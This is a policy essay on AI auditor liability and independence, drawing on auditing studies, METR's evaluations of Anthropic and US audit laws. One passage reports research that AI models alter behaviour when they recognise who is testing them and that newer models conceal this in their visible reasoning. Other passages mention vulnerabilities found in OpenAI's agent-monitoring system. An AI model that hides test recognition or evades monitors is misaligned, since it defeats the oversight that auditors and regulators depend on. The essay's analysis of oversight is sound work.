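If jurors raise the standard of care after bad outcomes, negligence can be worse than strict liability. Suppose they decide after each disaster that only a deep check would have been careful enough, and hold the gatekeeper liable for both disasters it missed. Standard checks then cost it $500 million and deep checks $400 million, so it will do deep checks on everyone. The total cost to society will be $100 million higher than necessary.

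Researchers have also compared negligence and strict liability by having people play auditors and investors for money. The field studies of American states showed that liability changes what auditors do, but nobody can switch a real country between the two rules. *The Methodology of Laboratory Markets and Its Implications for Agency Research* (1985) reported eight experiments with markets under the two rules, some with public prices and some with secret ones. Dopuch and King applied the comparison to auditing in *Negligence versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing* (1990, final version 1992).

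*Credibility of Financial Reporting and Auditor Independence Under Alternative Legal Systems* (Yu, 2006) describes one such game. A manager invests money and reports high or low earnings, and an auditor decides how hard to check. If earnings are actually low, the auditor discovers this 70 per cent of the time with high effort and 30 per cent with low effort. If the auditor misses it and the firm fails, the investors sue. Under strict liability they always win. Under negligence the court makes mistakes, and holds the auditor liable 30 per cent of the time after high effort and 70 per cent after low effort.

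An auditor who works hard can therefore expect to pay 9 per cent of the damages under negligence (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 49 per cent for a lazy one. Under strict liability the figures are 30 and 70 per cent. The gap is 40 points under both rules, so the auditor has the same incentive to work hard, although strict liability costs the careful auditor more than three times as much. Negligence provides this strong an incentive only because the court is right more often than not. If the court decided by coin toss, the gap would fall to 20 points.

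In *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability*, King and Schwartz (2000) tested strict liability and negligence, each with two ways of measuring damages. Out-of-pocket damages repay investors' losses, while the other measure pays an amount that doesn't depend on how much they invested. The experiment tested a 1997 model by Schwartz, which predicted that strict liability with the second measure would produce the best levels of audit effort and investment. Investors who know they will get everything back invest too much, because they no longer care whether the business is sound.

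The players' choices mostly moved in the direction the model predicted, but didn't match its exact predictions. Under strict liability with out-of-pocket damages, those playing auditors were best at guessing how much the others would invest, but least likely to respond with the most profitable choice. King and Schwartz concluded that something other than money was probably affecting them. So a drafter shouldn't rely too heavily on an exact threshold like one sixth, since real auditors on either side of it may not act as the model predicts.

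Full compensation could cause the same problem with AI. A hospital that can recover every dollar it loses because of a certified AI system has less reason to test the system itself. Patients don't raise this problem, because nobody would choose to be injured to collect damages.

### Several gatekeepers for one release

Tuch observes that most gatekeeper theory assumes a single gatekeeper, or several that could each stop the fraud alone. In *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010), he allows that one gatekeeper's ability to deter fraud may depend on the others, and compares gatekeepers to joint tortfeasors, people who together cause one injury.

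Adding a second auditor to the example could help a lot or not at all, depending on how much the two auditors' tests overlap. If both do standard checks and catch the same three systems, the second audit adds $100 million and prevents no harm, bringing the total cost to $600 million. If their tests are independent, each unsafe system has only a 16 per cent chance of slipping past both, and the expected total cost falls to $360 million, far less than with any single check. It would therefore make sense for a law that requires two gatekeepers to require that they use different tests.

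However, splitting liability can leave each party with too little at stake to run checks. If the seven possible gatekeepers for an AI release split each $200 million loss equally, each would pay about $29 million. That is below the $33 million at which the standard check becomes worthwhile, so all of them would skip it. The Future Society, a policy organization that replied to NTIA, proposed sharing liability between developers, deployers and auditors to keep all three diligent. In the example, a three-way split makes each share large enough to justify the check, but it might not if tests were more expensive.

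Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole sum from any defendant. Yu reported in 2006 that the United Kingdom and several other European countries used this rule for auditors, while auditors in Canada and New Zealand paid only their own share. Joint liability keeps the threat to each gatekeeper large, however many there are. But victims will pursue whoever has the most money, and for AI that will often be the cloud provider or the app store, which may know the least about the fault. Joint liability is therefore safer to combine with negligence than with strict liability.

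### Paying gatekeepers for results

Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, criticizes the law for motivating gatekeepers only with the threat of liability, which he argues can discourage useful work. Auditors have long resisted committing to look for fraud, and lawyers have long resisted any duty to investigate a company before it sells shares, because a gatekeeper that shows it can do a job may become liable for doing it badly.

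A reward could replace the threat in the example. If the state paid the gatekeeper a little over $33 million for each unsafe system it stopped, the standard check would pay for itself. Deep checks still wouldn't, because catching the fourth unsafe system costs an extra $300 million. Rewards also work on a start-up that has no assets to lose in court. But a reward for refusals gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse safe systems too, and it's hard to prove that an unreleased system would have hurt anyone.

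Cunningham describes a proposal by Hamdani and Kraakman that might avoid this. After an event such as false accounts, outside directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it, could sue for a reward by proving that they had not been negligent. For AI, a fund could pay an auditor that had refused in writing to approve a system if another firm then approved it and it did harm, since the harm would have shown that the refusal was right. Cunningham also mentions a proposal to reward securities lawyers with immunity if they are the first to report a client's violation.

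### Langenbucher's objections to strict liability for AI

Langenbucher notes that hardly anyone has proposed strict liability for AI gatekeepers, and she thinks the usual objections to it are stronger in their case. She would rely on publishing test methods and on rules about who may be a gatekeeper. But some of her objections apply to any form of liability, and one is stronger against negligence than against strict liability.

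Her main point is that the standards are unsettled. Financial auditors broadly agree on what "materiality" means, but experts still argue about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and she points out that the law's measure catches some kinds of discrimination and misses others. Lawsuits under such laws are hard to predict, which makes both the lawsuits and the insurance against them expensive.

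When someone is physically hurt, unsettled standards are mainly a problem for negligence. Under strict liability, a court only has to find that the system caused the injury, while under negligence it has to decide what a competent audit would have included. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* makes the same point about software in general, where lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases because nobody can say what the standard of care is. But when the harm is itself a breach of an unclear law, such as a ban on biased hiring, a court has to work out what the law means even under strict liability. This problem will fade as standards settle, and negligence will benefit most.

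Cost is a fair objection to strict liability, but a negligence standard can be expensive too. *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior*, an Atlanta Federal Reserve paper, cites reports that in the 1990s the six largest accounting firms were spending more than 15 per cent of their audit and accounting revenue on liability insurance, even though they could defeat most claims by showing they had taken care. Strict liability would simplify each case but lead to more cases.

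Langenbucher also expects nervous gatekeepers to demand too much of their clients. In the example, strict liability leads to exactly the right check, and the excess comes from jurors who raise the standard after the event. But a strictly liable gatekeeper that can't raise its fee to match the risk will still refuse systems that are worth releasing, because it pays for the harm they do but gets none of the benefit to users.

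Her point about access counts against strict liability in particular. A gatekeeper often sees only what it needs to answer one question, such as whether a model is biased, and may be unable to find the fault that later hurts someone. The Future Society similarly told NTIA that absolute liability wrongly assumes auditors can test for risks nobody has seen before. Under negligence, a court can ask what a careful auditor could have found with the same access. Strict liability might persuade auditors to insist on seeing more, but a large developer can refuse. The law would have to give auditors a right to see the model and its test results, because better standards won't get them that access.

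The last objection to strict liability is that it would make auditors pay when people take a certificate for one narrow test as proof that the whole product is safe. But under negligence, jurors may make the same mistake and expect tests that nobody hired the auditor to do. This misunderstanding persists in financial auditing, which has had settled standards for decades, so it probably won't fade as AI standards improve. Under either rule, a law could limit the problem by requiring each certificate to list the faults the auditor tested for and making the auditor liable only for those.

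## Deciding who picks, pays and checks the gatekeeper

A strict standard of liability doesn't stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. In most industries the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. Enron paid Andersen more for other services than for its audit, and bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

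### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. On paper the safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could not check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

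Regulators, auditors and plants all said the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants paid 24,000 on average and could buy a report for as little as 10,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, leaving about half under the old system and changing four things for the rest. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

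Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of those plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust, but 59 per cent of the colleges' repeat readings were over it. About 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have made up readings just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

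Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. False reporting didn't disappear, though. At plants under the new system, 39 per cent of the auditors' soot and dust readings were just below the limit, against 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

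The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, that would be a fall of about 40 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit was 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had used such penalties at about a tenth of the plants, cutting off their water or electricity.

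The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports, because capping a few extreme readings roughly halves it. The trial also tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the trial had no comparison group without them. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee alone leaves room for secret payments, and repeat checks alone leave the plant free to hire an auditor known for leniency.

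### Garages that compete to pass cars

New York State sets the price of a car emissions test but lets drivers choose the garage. A test costs about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most garages earn far more from servicing and repairs than from testing, so a garage that fails a car may lose a good customer. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year.

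Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so for each extra rival, stations passed roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The result held when Bennett and colleagues allowed for a car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. They also looked at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of universities and utilities, and so can't lose customers. Nearby rivals didn't make these stations more lenient.

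Stations in their first year of business responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. This is a bad sign for AI auditing, where many firms are new. It is also a problem for any scheme that licenses many private verifiers and lets developers choose among them, even if the government sets the fee.

The state supervised garages fairly actively by the standards of most industries. In 2010 it made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, at least one per station, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Garages evidently still worried more about losing customers than about a yearly check.

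### Remedies and what they cost

Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling certain consulting services to their audit clients, which removes a reward that outsiders can hardly see. A similar ban for AI would also stop evaluators from assessing their own work, a danger that Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises about firms that helped design the safeguards they evaluate. But it might exclude the people who know a developer's safeguards best, because they advised on them. It also wouldn't address the incentive created by the audit fee itself.

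Rotating auditors has a worse record. Gujarat's three-year limit on an auditor's work at a plant failed because the plant also chose the next auditor. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Rotation would be expensive for frontier models, because there are few evaluators and each new one has to learn how the developer works. It makes more sense if someone other than the developer picks the replacement.

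Accreditation keeps out incompetent firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends accreditation, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it, standard contract terms to prevent auditor shopping, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of experts. Gujarat's auditors were all accredited, so a certificate gives little assurance unless somebody repeats the measurements.

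If a regulator assigns the auditor, a developer can't reward leniency by hiring the lenient firm again. But the regulator has to know who is competent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A random draw among five firms could easily pick one without the right people. It would be safer to draw from a shortlist for each type of risk and let the developer object only to a conflict of interest.

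Paying gatekeepers from a pooled fee also stops the developer from pressuring them by paying less or late. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their pool, but a law would need a compulsory levy like the one that funds the American audit regulator. The audit fee in Gujarat nearly doubled, and most of the increase paid for measurements that auditors should already have been making. If a repeat visit cost as much as a first visit, repeating a fifth of the visits would bring the average cost per audit to 54,000 rupees, 2.25 times the old price. A milder reform is to make clients pay before they see the result. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment, although issuers could still choose the agency.

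Repeat inspection is harder to copy for AI. An audit team in Gujarat could check up to 15 plants a year, and one audit in five was repeated, so a team faced about three repeat checks. An evaluator with six frontier clients would face about one, which is too few to tell bad luck from bias. A regulator would do better to repeat part of every audit. The company or model being audited may also recognise a test and behave differently. Gujarat's auditors made appointments, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found in August 2026 that AI models change their behaviour depending on who they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised someone. The team repeating the audit would therefore have to hide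 its identity from the model as well as from the company.

The cheapest remedy is to have the auditor answer to a committee of independent directors, as American law requires for financial audits, so that managers who want to release a product can't sack the auditor for objecting. Langenbucher proposes a similar body for AI, designed to help people from different disciplines understand each other's findings. It would complement accreditation and independence rules for the gatekeeper, modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. A committee would make the company a better client, but the company would still be hiring and paying its own auditor.

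Langenbucher also proposes two layers of transparency. Gatekeepers would publish their testing methods and standards in general terms, and each system would get a compact certificate or score. Outsiders could then compare gatekeepers without seeing any client's secrets. However, a system could score well on a test that leaves out most of what matters. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, notes that New York City's audit rule for hiring software seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

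Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants much more disclosure for frontier models. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and she argues that the field can't develop standards by relying on experts' private judgment. Each position seems right for a different kind of product. A compact score could work for hiring software if hundreds of systems take the same test. For a frontier model, a score has no agreed meaning, so the underlying evidence should be published or at least shown to a regulator.

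### Who pays AI evaluators, and what they may publish

Some American statutes include independence clauses, but otherwise evaluators of frontier models work on terms they negotiate with developers. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, several large AI companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She is right about these omissions, though her company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

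METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, has mostly avoided the fee problem because donors fund it. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. For its largest assessment of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Donors can have their own interests, so any disclosure rule should cover them.

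METR needs access from developers, who can withdraw it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and promised that METR would publish its results. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve when six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes.

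The older terms were much weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

For the larger assessment, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. It concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most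 informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

Even so, the access revealed something the public would otherwise have missed. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called an overall figure above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models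 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had already published a disagreement in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about overall risk (METR, 2026). Publishing this about a company it depends on shows some independence. But no law makes a release conditional on METR's approval, so METR is closer to a whistleblower with good access than to a gatekeeper. Holding it liable for a release it couldn't stop would mainly give it a reason to stop evaluating.

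The critics Krywko quotes worry more about friendship than money. Chiodo expects evaluators who have a badge and a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Gujarat findings are some reassurance, because the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about a day at a plant each season, which gave them less chance to make friends than METR's staff had in eleven weeks at Anthropic.

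Edwards also expects commercial and political considerations to influence redactions, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Someone other than Anthropic would have to judge whether it had done so. A law could require the unredacted report to go to a regulator, which *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends in some cases.

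### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press (2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

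Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI did give METR some access. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found new vulnerabilities. But an employee who reads about the dismissals may well say less to an evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is correct. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. An audit contract could name the staff who may speak to the evaluator and the subjects they may discuss, so that both sides would have a written list to check in a dispute like this one. The law could forbid punishing staff for those conversations.

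### Measuring whether a checker works

A regulator could track four things for each gatekeeper, and the two studies supply benchmarks for them.

- The share of audits that end in a refusal, a failure or a written objection. Gujarat's auditors put 7 per cent of plants over the limit for soot and dust when the true figure was nearer 59 per cent. The share means little without a second measurement, because a low one may reflect good clients and a high one may reflect an auditor protecting itself.
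- Agreement with repeat checks, including the direction of the errors. Honest mistakes fall on both sides, but under Gujarat's old system the auditors' readings were on average 0.3 standard deviations too low.
- The share of results that only just pass. This needs a numerical threshold, which many AI tests lack.
- Clients lost after bad reports, compared with clients lost after good ones. In New York, failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return. There are too few frontier developers to calculate a percentage, though it counts in METR's favour that Anthropic widened its access five months after the critical review in May. Whenever an engagement ends, the regulator could require the developer and the evaluator each to explain why.

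## AI auditors under American law

No American law in force specifically makes an AI auditor liable for missing a danger. New York City requires employers to get audits of their hiring software, and Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire auditors from 2028, but both can fine only the company under audit. A careless auditor's main legal risk is an ordinary negligence claim, and no court seems to have applied negligence law to an AI audit yet.

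American lawmakers use the word "audit" for two jobs. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, which explains how it will test for dangers and limit them. In an adequacy assessment, an expert body judges whether that framework is good enough to keep the risk acceptable. A developer that promises only one weak test and runs it passes the compliance audit. Several American proposals would assign adequacy assessments to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers. One bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require both kinds of audit.

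| Measure | Who must get an audit | What the auditor checks | From when | What the measure does to an auditor that misses a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and ethnic group | 2023 | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | 2028 | Nothing |
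| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Compliance with state law, if a company asks | 2028 and 2029 | Possible loss of official status |
| White House accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Whether internal controls work | Signed September 2026 | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act bill, section 4 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's framework | A year after enactment | Nothing |
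| FRONTIER Act bill, section 5 | Very large frontier developers | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | A year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence | Loss of licence |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million the year before. From the same date, they must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The Senate passed the law by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

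A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act covers only certain causes, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The medical app from earlier falls outside the definition because it harms its users one at a time.

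The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read documents on the premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

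The act lists the topics a framework has to cover but sets no minimum for any of them, so the auditor can't fail a developer for setting weak standards. Developers also don't have to wait for an audit before releasing a model. They can release several models between audits, and another the day after a damning report. The Illinois auditor can't block a release, so it can prevent harm only if its report embarrasses the developer or prompts the state to act.

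Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Violations include failing to hire an auditor and breaking the company's own framework. The act sets no penalty for auditors, even for signing a false report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to find out what the developer had blacked out.

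The late start gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before then. A trial audit could help a developer fix faults, but it would also show the developer which auditors are lenient before it has to publish anything.

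### What happened in New York City

Local Law 144 is the only one of these mandates with a record to examine. An employer that uses software to score or screen job applicants must have it independently audited for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using software with a low ratio as long as it publishes the figure.

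Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does, so one that keeps a recruiter involved can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't tell whether it is right.

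Employers also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. A rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit, which might cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation. (Each day of use counts separately, so the total could still grow if the city pursued it.)

The city has rarely pursued it. Its consumer and worker protection department relies mainly on complaints, and it received two in the two years to mid-2025, according to a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, and about three-quarters never reached the department.

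Illinois should avoid the worst of this. Its thresholds are numerical, large developers must file a statement with the state every year, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, so a missing audit should be easy to spot. Poor audits may be harder to detect, because neither Illinois nor New York City licenses its auditors or repeats any of their work. Repeating auditors' work exposed the false pollution readings in Gujarat.

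### California, Virginia and the White House

California has started regulating AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. The governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of one of them, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. The list does not include failing to spot a danger, though a serious enough failure might count as evidence of incompetence.

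Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A 2025 draft would have given developers with a certificate a defence against injury claims. That would have recreated the problem of credit ratings, which banks kept buying for the legal benefit regardless of their quality. Under the final version, a developer can present its audit to a jury, but the victim's lawyers can point out any gaps in the auditor's testing.

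The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor that breaks the rules on independence or honesty can lose its place on the register, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. Removal is a serious penalty because it would shut the auditor out of this work in California. But an auditor that tests honestly and overlooks a danger has probably broken none of those rules.

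Virginia has only commissioned a study so far. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a law on licensing IVOs, which could reach legislators in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

At the national level, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each board evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

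According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the pact's auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is narrower than assessing whether the systems are safe, since a system can work as intended and still help someone build a weapon. The pact is a moral promise, so breaking it carries no legal penalty, but regulators could treat it as ordinary deception if a company falsely told customers that it had passed an independent audit.

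### Suing a careless auditor

None of the state laws bars a lawsuit against an auditor. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it leaves rights under other law intact. Someone injured by a badly audited model could therefore sue the auditor for negligence. That claim would be harder to win because the auditor's contract is with the developer, not the victim. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo protected auditors from negligence claims by people outside the contract who had lost money, but American courts have been more willing to allow such claims from people who were physically hurt.

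The usual rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1965. Many state courts follow it. It applies to anyone who provides a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people. If they do the work carelessly and someone suffers physical harm as a result, they are liable in any of these situations:

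- their carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- they had taken on a duty that their client owed to the victim;
- the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on their work.

Courts have applied the rule, or reasoning close to it, to organisations that put seals of approval on products. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a man. Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests products for safety, had approved the design but had neither made nor sold the extinguisher. A federal court in Delaware refused to throw out the claim that the organisation had tested the design carelessly.

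In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good ones. She claimed that it had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher, Hearst, for negligent misrepresentation, but rejected strict liability. It reasoned that the magazine, by granting the seal, had endorsed the shoes' general design and materials, and that only those who make and supply a product should be liable for a defect in a single item.

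These cases help a victim who can show that an AI auditor skipped a test it had agreed to run. They help much less against an auditor that ran every test in a weak framework, because the auditor is responsible only for the service it undertook. *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) suggests how a court might treat an auditor that assesses whether a framework is adequate. New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the association, which set standards for blood banks and accredited them, after a patient caught HIV from a transfusion. The association had misjudged which precautions were necessary, and an IVO's business would be to make judgements of that kind.

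An AI auditor would still have good defences. The woman in *Hanberry* had relied on the seal, but the victims of a biological attack will never have heard of the audit, so they would have to show that the developer relied on it. They would also have to show that a competent audit would have prevented the harm. That would be hard, because the Illinois act lets a developer release a model whatever the auditor finds, and the developer may well testify that it would have released the model anyway. Section 324A also covers only physical harm to people or property, so it wouldn't help a bank that lost money to an AI-run fraud.

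An auditor could further protect itself by having the developer promise to pay any damages the auditor owes. Neither the ban on financial interests nor the ban on result-based fees in Illinois clearly prevents this. The SEC does not consider a financial auditor independent if it accepts such a promise from an audit client, and an AI audit law could easily adopt the same rule.

### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

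Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It has five original cosponsors, including the Florida Republican Scott Franklin and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed it. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

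A "large" frontier developer under the bill has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Any competent and independent third party could do the audit without a licence.

A developer counts as "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about any weaknesses, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether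 that response is enough.

The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If this is a simple expected-value test, it is lenient. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $5 trillion loss would pass if its anticipated benefits were worth more than $5 billion.

An IVO couldn't stop a release itself. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days while preparing a longer order, and violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Because the 72 hours start only when the IVO makes its determination, it could postpone the deadline by waiting to decide, though the six-monthly reports would limit how long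 it could wait.

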